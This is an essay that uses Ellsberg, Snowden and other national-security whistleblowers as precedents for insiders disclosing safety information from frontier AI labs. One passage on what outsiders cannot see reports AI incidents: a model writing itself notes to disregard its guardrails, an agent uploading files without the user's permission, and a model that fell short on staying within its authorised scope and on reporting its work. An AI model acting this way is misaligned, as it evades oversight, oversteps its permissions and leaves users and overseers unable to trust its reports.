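# National-security whistleblowers as precedents for disclosures from AI labs

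## State secrets, company secrets and the people who disclose them

A national-security whistleblower is someone who works for a government, or for one of its contractors, and discloses its secrets to expose wrongdoing or danger. The best-known American cases are Daniel Ellsberg and Edward Snowden. Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions about Vietnam, in 1971. Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance in 2013. Both acted without permission, on their own moral judgment. People who work at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now hold confidential information about how safe those models are, and some face a choice that looks very similar.

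Many people think Daniel Ellsberg was right to leak the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US involvement in Vietnam. That judgment may apply in large part, or hardly at all, to an AI researcher who gives a reporter an internal safety report. An AI company is not a government, and a safety report may or may not resemble the history of a war. It therefore helps to compare the secrets before comparing the people who disclosed them.

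### How a state keeps secrets

The American system for classifying government information rests mainly on presidential orders. Congress has legislated on parts of it, but presidents have more regularly decided who may classify information, who may see it and when it becomes public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying information (the text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page). An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. It must concern a subject the order lists, such as military plans, intelligence sources or weapons of mass destruction. Finally, the official must be able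 to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Information is classified as Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage.

A person needs three things to read classified information: a clearance (an official finding of eligibility for access), a signed non-disclosure agreement, and a "need-to-know", meaning that the person's work requires that particular information. A Top Secret clearance does not entitle an analyst who works on Korea to browse the files on Iran. The standard agreement, Standard Form 312, binds the signer for life unless the government releases the signer in writing.

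ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reports that 4,243,937 people had passed this screening and were eligible for access on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 had access, including 1,251,958 at Top Secret. Need-to-know rules limit which material each person can see, so any single document has far fewer readers.

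The order also sets limits on secrecy that matter for the comparison with companies. Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and no information may stay classified indefinitely. Someone who holds a document and believes in good faith that its classification is improper is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must protect that person from retribution. These rules may not restrain officials much in practice, because the officials who might be embarrassed are often the ones who decide. Under the order, they must not classify information when they have significant doubt about the need to, but this rule creates no right that a court could enforce.

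### How an AI company keeps secrets

A company first protects its secrets through the employment contract, in which employees promise not to share confidential information. In July 2024, insiders objected that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before taking a concern to a regulator, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025). OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and it published its whistleblowing policy a few months later.

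Trade secret law covers commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Courts may refuse to protect information that a company let circulate freely, so companies have a legal reason to restrict access to more than they otherwise might. The definition does not distinguish between a training method and a failed safety test, so a company can at least try to claim the failed test as a trade secret if it has commercial value and the company guards it.

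Employees who disclose also risk losing money. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them without showing cause, and dismissal can cost them large future payouts. Abra Ganz and Karl Koch, who work on AI policy and whistleblower support, cite self-reported data in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. These figures are rough, and what a dismissed employee forfeits depends on the terms of the grant, but employees can feel the pressure without knowing those terms. Staff without US citizenship also risk losing the right to remain in the country, because their visas depend on the employer.

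Finally, companies have come to resemble intelligence agencies in how they restrict access to information. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, relaying a 2025 Financial Times report, describes "information tenting," under which employees may discuss a project only with colleagues specifically cleared for it. OpenAI applied this to its o1 model during development, when it was codenamed Strawberry. It also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved a connection, partly to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. These precautions are legitimate, since anyone who steals the weights has the model, and safety-minded employees have as much reason as anyone to want to prevent that.

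The two systems of secrecy have begun to overlap. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to share the assessments with developers as appropriate. An engineer with a clearance could therefore receive a classified assessment of a model they helped build. The company's own test of the same model, with much the same result, would normally be only a commercial secret, because the government neither produced nor controls it. Disclosing the classified assessment would put the engineer in a very different legal position from disclosing the company's test, though a member of the public might not notice any difference between the two documents.

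### Leaking, whistleblowing, civil disobedience and espionage

People use these four words loosely, often to praise or condemn.

A person makes an *unauthorised disclosure*, or *leak*, by passing on information that a law, an employer's rule or a contract forbids them to share. The term applies whatever the person's motive. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked classified documents by posting them in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He posted them largely for an audience of friends and was not trying to expose anything.

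*Whistleblowing* is disclosure by an insider, authorised or not, meant to expose wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. In 2021 Frances Haugen took internal Facebook research to the US securities regulator, a route the law provides for, and to the press, which her employer's rules forbade. Both disclosures were whistleblowing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Peter Jubb's narrower definition, which requires a disclosure to reach an outside body able to put things right, get onto the public record, and concern "non-trivial illegality or other wrongdoing". Under that definition, a researcher who warns the company's board is not a whistleblower, and neither, it seems, is one who reveals a hazard that arose without wrongdoing. The wider definition suits AI better, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. Ganz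 and Koch find the same gap in existing statutes, many of which protect only reports of lawbreaking.

Slavkovik and colleagues describe *civil disobedience* as deliberately and publicly breaking a law that one thinks is seriously wrong, and welcoming the penalty, in order to change the law. Rosa Parks, for example, kept her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery in 1955 and let the police arrest her. Whistleblowers may stay anonymous, and they usually want an investigation and do not object to secrecy itself. Ellsberg came close to civil disobedience because he gave himself up and stood trial, but he was protesting the war rather than the law on documents that he broke.

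*Espionage* is the covert passing of secrets to a foreign power for its benefit. Aldrich Ames, a Central Intelligence Agency officer, sold Moscow the names of people spying for the United States. He needed to keep the American public from learning what he had handed over, whereas a person who goes to a newspaper wants the public to read it. American prosecutors have charged both spies and people who disclosed secrets to the press under the Espionage Act of 1917, so a charge under the Act does not show that someone was a spy.

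The researcher with the safety report is certainly leaking, and is also a whistleblower if they mean to expose a danger. "Civil disobedience" is an awkward label because the researcher may have broken a contract but no public law.

### What outsiders cannot see

None of this would matter much if outsiders could find out for themselves how safe a frontier model is. Mostly they cannot.

A company tests its models before release and decides how much of the results to publish. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that a company allows to examine its models or safety practices, see more than the public does, but on the company's terms. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story of October 2026, gives two examples involving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" but told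 its own employees to withhold some categories of information, including model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

Incident records are similar. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, which it had found during training or evaluation over the preceding months. In one, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, an unreleased research model wrote instructions into its own notes to disregard its normal guardrails. In another, an AI agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. The public learned of the six cases when OpenAI chose to publish them, and cannot check whether there were others.

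Internal objections are even harder to observe, because they may exist only in meetings and messages. That same month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of discussing its model designs with an outside safety researcher. A week earlier, its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones. The three told the Journal that they had warned colleagues about possible new architectures that could speed up progress while making systems harder to understand or control. These warnings became widely known only after the dismissals. OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". They dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

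OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and its head of safety systems told the public in one sentence that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users. Outsiders cannot run the model to check how far short it fell. A company can still use an unreleased model internally, and Transformer notes that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge at that stage, long before customers see the product.

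Ganz and Koch conclude that employees are much better placed than regulators to detect risks. They add that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. The first claim seems right because so much of the evidence stays inside the companies. The fraud figures support it less than they appear to, because fraud is familiar and illegal, and insiders may be less reliable at recognising a hazard that nobody has seen before.

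### Arguing from a precedent

An argument from precedent applies the verdict on an earlier case to a new one. Courts do this with earlier rulings, and anyone can do it with moral judgments, although no rule obliges people to follow an earlier moral judgment. In both settings, the verdict applies only to the extent that the new case shares the features that justified it.

It helps to state the verdict precisely first, because "Ellsberg was right" might mean that he was right to approach members of Congress, right to approach newspapers, or right to release those particular volumes, and a person can accept one of these and reject another. The next step is to find out what the verdict depends on, which can be done by changing one feature of the old case and checking whether the verdict changes. If the Pentagon Papers had included instructions for building a warhead, most of Ellsberg's admirers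 would think less of him, so the absence of such material must be part of what justified him. If the study had filled twenty volumes instead of forty-seven, nobody would change their mind. The features that affect the verdict are the ones to look for in the new case, along with any new feature that would have counted against Ellsberg in 1971.

A weakness of the method is the choice of precedent. People remember Ellsberg partly because his disclosure mattered, and they do not cite the leaks that achieved nothing or got someone hurt. Snowden is a useful precedent because his disclosures still divide opinion, which makes the comparison less comfortable.

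Five features of the secrets themselves seem likely to affect the verdict.

- **Who owns the secret.** A government acts on behalf of its citizens, so Ellsberg's defenders can argue that he gave voters information to which they already had a claim. A company's test results are private property. The AI researcher needs some other ground, most plausibly that people whom a hazard threatens are entitled to hear about it.
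- **By what authority it is kept.** Classification comes from an elected president, under rules that forbid using it to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. A company may keep a bad result quiet because it is embarrassing, unless some law requires publication. This makes the company's claim to silence look weaker. On the other side, the employee made a promise, and colleagues rely on it. OpenAI told CBS News that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. A company that expects leaks may simply stop telling its safety staff things, which would be a real loss.
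- **What penalty backs it.** Leakers of classified information risk prison, while AI staff mostly risk their jobs, their equity and a lawsuit. It is tempting to infer that if breaking the graver rule can be right, breaking the lighter one must be easier to justify. But a penalty measures how badly someone wants silence, which is a poor measure of how wrong it is to speak. Penalties are better evidence about the discloser, since a person who accepts a heavy cost is probably sincere.
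- **How many people hold it.** A widely held secret gives many people the chance to disclose it, including the one with the worst judgment. A secret inside a small project team may stay hidden if a few people keep quiet, and its source is easier to identify.
- **Whether release can be undone.** Under the 2009 order a leak does not declassify a document, whereas a trade secret stops being one when it becomes generally known. In practice neither owner can recall the copies. The difference that matters is what a stranger can do with them, and a history of a war and a set of model weights are very far apart on that score.

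These features describe the secret. To judge the disclosure itself, one has to ask six questions, in this order:

1. What did the person actually do, and how?
2. What did the law forbid, and what other routes did it offer?
3. Does the material contain evidence of a danger, or knowledge that is itself dangerous?
4. What did the disclosure change, and what did it cost?
5. Was it morally permissible to break the secrecy?
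6. How far should anyone trust one person's judgment, when others knew the same things and stayed silent?

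## What Ellsberg and Snowden disclosed, and how

Ellsberg helped plan the Vietnam War before he exposed how it was conducted. A former Marine with a Harvard doctorate on decisions under uncertainty, he worked in the Pentagon in 1964 and 1965, while officials drew up options for bombing North Vietnam. He then spent two years in Vietnam for the State Department before returning to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California with close ties to the government. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, commissioned thirty-six scholars to write a secret history of the war, according to Malcolm Gladwell's *Daniel Ellsberg, Edward Snowden, and the Modern Whistle-Blower* (2016). Ellsberg drafted a part on the decisions of 1961.

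The finished study filled forty-seven volumes and about 7,000 pages. Pentagon officials marked it Top Secret and made only fifteen copies, according to Famous Trials, a legal-history website. They feared that its release would make foreign governments reluctant to negotiate secretly with the United States, and that parts of it would expose wiretaps and other sources of intelligence. One set went to RAND, where Ellsberg read all of it. When a Boston Globe reporter asked him in 1971 who else had read the whole study, he could name only two people.

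According to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn't you go to prison to help end this war?*, Ellsberg found that one president after another had misled the public about why the United States was escalating and how the war was going. In October 1961, for example, General Maxwell Taylor cabled President Kennedy that sending ground combat troops was "an essential action" and that their supposed role as engineers was a cover story that would not stay plausible for long. The public heard the opposite at the time, and Taylor was still denying on television in June 1971 that he had recommended combat forces. Days later the New York Times printed his cables.

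Ellsberg was persuaded by the repetition of private pessimism and public reassurance over the two decades covered by the Pentagon Papers. He did not think any one page mattered much. He believed a reader needed perhaps a thousand pages to feel the force of the repetition, so he always wanted a newspaper to print a great deal.

In late September 1969, Ellsberg told Anthony Russo, a former RAND colleague, that he had been reading a study full of examples of high-level lying. Russo replied, "You ought to put that out." Ellsberg recalls in *Nuclear Hero's "Crime" Was Making Us Safer* that he asked Russo for help a week later, and in October they began photocopying the study. By then Ellsberg believed that President Nixon was secretly preparing to widen the war, as his predecessors had.

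### Ellsberg's approaches to Congress

Ellsberg took the Pentagon Papers to politicians before he took them to newspapers. His memoir *Secrets* (2002) is the fullest account, though it gives his own side. The chapter posted on his website as *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress* describes a series of hopeful meetings that produced no results.

Ellsberg first took the Pentagon Papers to Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and opposed the war, in autumn 1969. By December 1970 Fulbright had nearly all of them. But public interest in hearings had faded, and Fulbright's aide Norvil Jones worried that if Fulbright released the papers, the executive branch might stop sending classified material to the whole Senate. Fulbright asked the defence secretary for an official copy several times without success. "Isn't it after all only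 history?" he said to Ellsberg. Jones suggested giving the papers to the New York Times.

George McGovern, a senator who was running for president, agreed in January 1971 to read the papers into the Senate record. He showed Ellsberg the passage in the Constitution under which nobody could question a senator about words spoken on the floor. A week later he called to say he could not do it. He had consulted Senator Gaylord Nelson, who told him that a presidential candidate could not take such a step. Ellsberg had also sounded out Nelson, found him unwilling to try anything unconventional, and never offered him the documents.

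Senator Charles Mathias, a Republican, found the study too old and asked for something on Nixon. Ellsberg gave him about 500 pages of National Security Council papers from 1969, including a review of Vietnam policy known as NSSM-1. Mathias was enthusiastic but did nothing with them for months. Representative Pete McCloskey was willing to release the study but wanted to request it officially first. Ellsberg had also urged Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, to read at least the summaries.

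The legislators refused because they feared for a candidacy or for the Senate's access to secrets, or because they doubted that old documents would change anything. They were not in legal danger, since the Constitution protected them. Each reason was respectable, and together they kept the study out of public view for more than a year. McCloskey and an aide to McGovern both confirmed to Newsweek in June 1971 that Ellsberg had offered them classified documents, so the central claim does not rest on his word alone. Ellsberg did not use an authorised channel, and he said himself that all his disclosures, including the one to Fulbright, broke the secrecy regulations.

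Ellsberg's wife, Patricia, asked him why he was so sure the senators were wrong. He answered that they might be right, but that they had not read the documents. "So I can't go by their judgment," he said. "I have to rely on my own."

### The New York Times

On 2 March 1971 Ellsberg spent a night talking with Neil Sheehan, a Times reporter he knew from Vietnam. *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan*, two further chapters of the memoir posted on the website, describes what followed. Ellsberg let Sheehan read the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and take notes, but refused him a copy. He first wanted assurances that the Times would publish the story and give it many pages over several days. Until then he feared that someone at the paper would alert the FBI, which might seize his remaining copies.

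Sheehan copied the study anyway. He had a key to the apartment where Ellsberg kept it, and he and his wife took the papers to a copy shop while Ellsberg was out of town. On 23 March he told his bureau chief, "I got it all," according to The Intercept (2023). In April Ellsberg agreed to hand over a set, still believing that the editors were undecided. By then, a team of Times journalists had been working on the documents in hotel rooms for weeks. On 12 June, the day before the first story, Ellsberg learned from another Times editor, who did not know he was the source, that publication was imminent.

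Ellsberg gave the study's four volumes on diplomatic negotiations to Fulbright but withheld them from newspapers. He has explained that he did not want to get in the way of peace talks. Those volumes were also the most likely to justify the officials' fear about secret diplomacy. But in the week the stories appeared, he told Newsweek's editors that every word of the study should be published in some form and that this could do no harm to national security. Both statements come from *Going Underground*, the memoir's chapter on that fortnight. He may have meant that the negotiation volumes could be published later, but he did not mention that exception to the editors.

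On 15 June a federal judge temporarily stopped the Times from printing more. Ellsberg gave a set to Ben Bagdikian of the Washington Post on the condition that the Post keep his name out of print, omit the message numbers and transmission times of any cables, and pass a duplicate set to Senator Mike Gravel. He did not believe the cable details would compromise American codes, but he expected the government to claim they would. As courts stopped one newspaper after another, he and his friends supplied others, until about twenty had printed sections. Gravel read part of the study into the record of a Senate subcommittee on the night of 29 June, and the Supreme Court lifted the injunctions the next day.

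Ellsberg spent thirteen days in hiding in Cambridge. A magistrate issued a warrant for his arrest on 25 June, and his lawyer told him to give himself up. "I can't do that," he answered. "I still have some more copies of the papers to distribute." He surrendered on 28 June, after his helpers had delivered the last sets. Outside the courthouse he said that he had acted on his sole initiative and was ready "to answer to all the consequences". The court released him on bail two hours later.

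### Snowden's access and the programmes he revealed

Snowden got access to the secrets through his work on the computers that stored them. He left school early, worked for the CIA as a communications technician from 2006 to 2009, and then joined Dell, which maintained systems for the National Security Agency (NSA). From March 2012 he was a systems administrator for the agency in Hawaii, where his job included moving large numbers of files between servers. A year later he became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. He has said he took the job to get access to more documents.

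The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) is the most detailed official account, but the committee was hostile to Snowden and did not interview him. Its staff did not speak directly to his colleagues and supervisors but to officials who had read reports of interviews with them. Most of the text was still secret when the committee announced its findings. The committee sometimes claims more than its evidence supports. For example, it states flatly in the summary that Snowden never gained a high-school equivalency certificate, but notes in a footnote that an associate of his claims to have seen official records of one. The committee's dates, which come mainly from NSA records, are more useful than its descriptions of his character.

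On that timeline, mass downloading began on 12 July 2012. Snowden first used automated tools that copied whatever they reached on internal networks. According to the committee, he then searched other employees' personal drives and persuaded several colleagues to let him use their credentials, and one of those colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), he writes that most of what he gave journalists came through Heartbeat, a system he had built as part of his job to gather documents from across the intelligence agencies.

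The first story appeared in the Guardian on 5 June 2013. It reproduced a secret court order that required Verizon, a telephone company, to give the NSA a daily record of the numbers, times and durations of its customers' calls, but not the conversations. Millions of these customers were Americans under no suspicion. Three months earlier James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

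The next day the Guardian and the Washington Post described PRISM, under which the NSA obtained emails, chats and files from large American internet companies. Its legal basis, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets the government target foreigners outside the United States, but the surveillance also picks up their communications with Americans. Later stories covered "upstream" collection from the cables that carry internet traffic, a similar British programme called Tempora, the tapping of links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, and efforts to weaken commercial encryption.

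A single verdict on "the Snowden leak" probably cannot cover all of this. The Verizon order, which closely resembles Taylor's cables, showed Americans that their government was collecting records about them while a senior official denied it. Snowden also disclosed some documents about spying on foreign states, which mostly showed an intelligence agency doing its job. While in Hong Kong, he told the South China Morning Post about American hacking of computers there and in mainland China. That disclosure is harder to defend as information that American voters needed.

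### What he took, what he handed over and what the press printed

Three quantities are easy to confuse here, and only the smallest is reasonably clear.

The House Intelligence Committee says Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents from two classified networks. Snowden has said the true figure is much lower. Outsiders cannot check whether officials have reliably distinguished the files he took from those he copied within the network or only opened.

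Estimates of how many documents Snowden gave to journalists vary widely. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, estimated between 50,000 and 200,000 in late 2013. Glenn Greenwald, one of the recipients, had given a figure of 15,000 to 20,000 that summer. They may have been counting different sets, since several people received material and some files contained many other files.

The committee reports that by August 2016 the press had printed or cited less than 0.1 per cent of the 1.5 million documents, which is fewer than 1,500.

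Snowden took more than the press printed, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. His critics infer that he stole a vast amount that had nothing to do with privacy, and the committee says the great majority concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes. His defenders infer that the journalists showed restraint. Both could be right, because Snowden took the material and other people published it.

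Snowden said in June 2013 that he had "carefully evaluated every single document" he disclosed. If he meant that he read each one closely, the larger estimates of their number make the claim implausible. A person who spent one minute on each of 1.5 million documents would need about twelve years of full-time work. Even 50,000 documents would take around five months. He could have judged many by their titles or folders, but that would not reveal a sensitive name on the thirtieth page.

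### Journalists as filters

Snowden dealt with this difficulty by letting other people make the final selection. He writes in *Permanent Record* that he considered publishing the material himself or through WikiLeaks, which by then favoured releasing documents unaltered, and decided against both. He chose Greenwald, the filmmaker Laura Poitras and Barton Gellman of the Washington Post to decide what the public needed to know and to give the government a chance to object before publication.

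The Post went against Snowden's wishes at least once. Gellman has written that Snowden asked the paper to guarantee it would publish all forty-one slides of the PRISM presentation within seventy-two hours. Gellman refused to promise anything. The Post asked officials about possible harm and at first printed only four slides. This counts in favour of letting journalists decide what to publish, since their review would be worthless if they always agreed with the source. It also somewhat weakens the claim that Snowden left the decisions to others from the start.

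Reporters are well placed to filter leaked documents because they are used to judging what is newsworthy, have editors and lawyers, and can ask officials what a document would reveal. But they also make mistakes. In 2014 the New York Times published an NSA file with a faulty redaction that exposed an employee's name and a surveillance target. The larger weakness is that every reporter who holds an archive of secrets is another person a foreign intelligence service might steal it from, however carefully the reporter chooses what to publish.

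Ellsberg used the press differently, doing most of the filtering himself before he met Sheehan and bargaining with editors for a minimum amount of coverage, never a maximum. He also learned how little control a source keeps. He told Sheehan that the Times could print whatever it chose once it had a copy, but by the time he handed one over, he no longer controlled that decision.

### Whether Snowden complained first

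Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials. The House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that he had raised the legality or morality of surveillance with any official at the CIA or the NSA. It did find that he knew how to make a complaint, because in 2006, within months of joining the CIA, he had taken a dispute over training and morale to one of its ten most senior executives and then to the inspector general.

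One written exchange bears on whether Snowden raised concerns inside the NSA. On 5 April 2013 he emailed the agency's lawyers to ask whether a training course was right to rank executive orders alongside statutes. A lawyer replied three days later that an executive order cannot override a statute. Snowden's email did not mention surveillance programmes or object to anything, though someone worried about unlawful surveillance might well ask the same question. By then he had been downloading documents for nearly nine months and had contacted Greenwald and Poitras.

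Snowden could have raised concerns in conversation with a manager without leaving a record, and colleagues who heard him had little reason to say so after the leak. Still, he should be able to supply some evidence for his claim, and he has not named the officials he says he told. The fair reading is that he may have voiced doubts informally but made no formal complaint about the programmes he later exposed. He and the committee also disagree on a separate question, whether a formal complaint would have been safe or useful for a contractor.

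### Hong Kong and Moscow

In mid-May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed leave for medical treatment and flew to Hong Kong, where he met Greenwald and Poitras. On 9 June, four days after the first story, he identified himself in a video interview with the Guardian. American prosecutors charged him that month. On 23 June he flew to Moscow, and the next day he did not board the flight to Havana he was booked on. The State Department had cancelled his passport, and Russian authorities kept him in the airport's transit area until 1 August, when Russia granted him asylum. He became a Russian citizen in 2022.

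Snowden says he meant only to pass through Russia on his way to Latin America, and that he gave all his documents to journalists before leaving Hong Kong. The House Intelligence Committee states in its published highlights that he "has had, and continues to have, contact with Russian intelligence services". The public version leaves out the supporting evidence. It also cites a Russian politician's remark that Snowden had shared intelligence, but this is weak support because the politician had political reasons to say so whether or not he knew. Some contact would not be surprising for a former American intelligence contractor living in Moscow, and it would not prove that he handed anything over.

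### The good leaker and the bad leaker

Many people who admire Ellsberg condemn Snowden. Gladwell gave one version of the contrast in the New Yorker in December 2016. Ellsberg was the sort of man who gave Henry Kissinger career advice, and Gladwell wrote that this put him "in stark contrast" with Snowden, the technician whom people treat as his heir. Snowden learned secrets because he serviced the machines. Gladwell added that a Snowden of 1967 would have blown the whistle on Ellsberg.

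Several critics called Gladwell's distinction between Ellsberg and Snowden snobbery. The technology site Techdirt, in *Malcolm Gladwell's Ridiculous Attack On Ed Snowden*, called his picture of whistleblowing as a gentleman's pursuit historical fiction. EFF, a digital-rights organisation that has worked with whistleblowers' material, rejected both his conclusion and his reasoning. Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer who was in prison for disclosing secrets to a reporter, wrote in *Of Scarecrows and Whistleblowers* that he found the distinction troubling.

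The critics are right that rank should not matter in itself. A junior technician can recognise a false statement to the Senate as well as a Harvard PhD can. But a better argument, close to Gladwell's, is that somebody who has worked on a policy can tell which details are dangerous. Ellsberg had read every page he gave away and had helped to write some of them. Snowden could not have had time to learn his archive that well, even if he acted in good faith.

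Even so, Ellsberg was less careful about what he disclosed, and to whom, than the legend suggests. The papers he gave Mathias were recent documents from the administration then in office. He also gave parts of the study to researchers at a left-wing think tank and to the historian Howard Zinn, had thousands of pages copied at commercial shops, and left boxes with friends who mostly did not know what was in them. A foreign agent could easily have stolen a set in the spring of 1971. Ellsberg knew what the documents contained, which makes his carelessness easier to forgive, but someone who handled more dangerous material the same way would deserve much less sympathy.

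The contrast in motive is weaker still. The House Intelligence Committee (2016), announcing its unanimous vote to adopt the report, called Snowden "a disgruntled employee" whom managers had reprimanded on 22 June 2012, about three weeks before he began downloading documents. The timing is suggestive. It also undermines his statement that Clapper's testimony in March 2013 was his breaking point, because he had been collecting documents for eight months by then. But the committee's evidence includes a co-worker from an earlier posting who remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. Another colleague remembered him as having no qualms about the NSA's mission. Snowden may have acted from both grievance and principle, and his motive does not affect the authenticity of the Verizon order.

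Ellsberg made the clearer effort to use other channels first. He spent well over a year trying to persuade legislators to act before the Times had a copy of the Pentagon Papers, and Snowden can point to no comparable effort. Snowden was more open about his identity. He named himself within four days of the first story, whereas Ellsberg did not publicly acknowledge his role until he surrendered. Ellsberg had refused to confirm it to Newsweek or, on 23 June, to Walter Cronkite of CBS, because he did not want to goad the government into prosecuting him.

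The contrast between Ellsberg and Snowden probably rests mainly on how each faced punishment. Ellsberg stood trial, although the judge dismissed the case in 1973 because of government misconduct. Snowden left the country, and the House committee held this against his claim to be practising civil disobedience. Ellsberg rejected this contrast in a Washington Post article of July 2013, writing, "The country I stayed in was a different America, a long time ago." He had been free on bail throughout his prosecution and had used the time to speak against the war, but he expected that Snowden would await trial in a cell, cut off from the press. He also compared his own days in hiding to Snowden's flight to Hong Kong.

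The argument has merit, since surrendering harmed Ellsberg less than people now suppose, and he did it after he had finished distributing the papers. But it justifies Snowden's flight to Hong Kong better than his stay in Moscow, where his safety has depended on a government that had good reason to want what he knew. He may not have intended to stay in Russia, but he chose a route through it while carrying years of knowledge about American intelligence. That put other people's security at risk in a way that Ellsberg, who hid a few streets from his own apartment, never did.

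## How the state treated its leakers: complaint channels and prosecutions

Under American law in the spring of 2013, Snowden, as a contractor, could complain to several officials but had little protection if his employer punished him for it.

Most of these officials are inspectors general, who audit an agency from within and investigate complaints about it with some independence from its head. The NSA, the CIA and the Defense Department each have one, and a 2010 law created another for the intelligence agencies as a group. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave employees and contractors a route to Congress. Someone with an "urgent concern" takes it to the inspector general, who has fourteen days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general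 rejects the complaint, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first tell the head of the agency and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures* says an urgent concern can be a serious or flagrant problem, an abuse, or a violation of law or executive order. The Act excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If it had existed in 1969, Ellsberg would have struggled to fit his complaint that four presidents had misled the public about a war into this definition. The Verizon order fits better, but a secret court had approved it and the intelligence committees already knew about the programme. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on one of them, had been hinting at it since 2011 because secrecy rules stopped him from describing it. A complaint would probably have achieved little, because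 the people receiving it already knew about the programme and either approved of it or could not speak about it.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set out a procedure for complaints but gave complainants no specific protection (Congressional Research Service, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections*, 2019). President Obama introduced such protection in October 2012, when he signed Presidential Policy Directive 19. The directive forbids agencies to dismiss employees or revoke their clearances for using an authorised channel, and it allows inspectors general from outside the agency to review a claim of reprisal. But its ban on job reprisals did not cover contractors, a gap Congress addressed only in early 2018 (DeVine 2019, an earlier edition of the same study).

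The House Intelligence Committee says that contractors regularly brought it complaints under the 1998 Act and that Snowden could have done the same. He could have, but Booz Allen could then have dismissed him. He lost much more than a job by leaking, so fear of dismissal alone cannot explain why he never took a complaint to the committee. Neither the rules at the time nor the current ones protect someone who gives classified information to the press.

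### Thomas Drake and the complaint about Trailblazer

Snowden has also pointed to what happened to earlier NSA staff who complained. In the late 1990s William Binney, a mathematician and senior technical official at the agency, helped build ThinThread, a system for sifting growing internet traffic. It encrypted Americans' data until a court authorised access. The agency's leaders preferred Trailblazer, a far more expensive programme that relied on outside contractors. Binney and two colleagues, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, retired in October 2001. A year later they and Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA as a House Intelligence Committee staffer, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that Trailblazer was wasting public money. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the agency, gave the investigators documents and testimony.

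The inspector general's audit, finished in December 2004, largely supported them. It found that the NSA was using its resources inefficiently and might end up with a less capable system that cost more. The agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. The channel partly worked for the complaint about waste, though the public did not get a copy of the audit until 2011, and that copy was heavily redacted.

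In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants. The FBI looked for the source and came to suspect the people who had complained about Trailblazer. In July 2007 agents searched the homes of Binney, Wiebe, Loomis and Roark. Binney says an agent pointed a gun at him in his bathroom. Agents searched Drake's house that November. Prosecutors never charged the other four and did not accuse Drake of being the Times's source.

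Drake was more exposed because he had also told a Baltimore Sun reporter about mismanagement at the agency, using information that he says was unclassified. In April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts carrying a total of up to 35 years in prison. Five were for keeping national defence information at home. Drake said some of the documents were left over from the inspector general's inquiry. The case collapsed in June 2011, days before the trial, when prosecutors withdrew exhibits rather than reveal more about NSA technology in court. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer. Judge Richard Bennett sentenced him to a year's probation and 240 hours of community service, and called it unconscionable that the government had waited two and a half years after the search to charge him.

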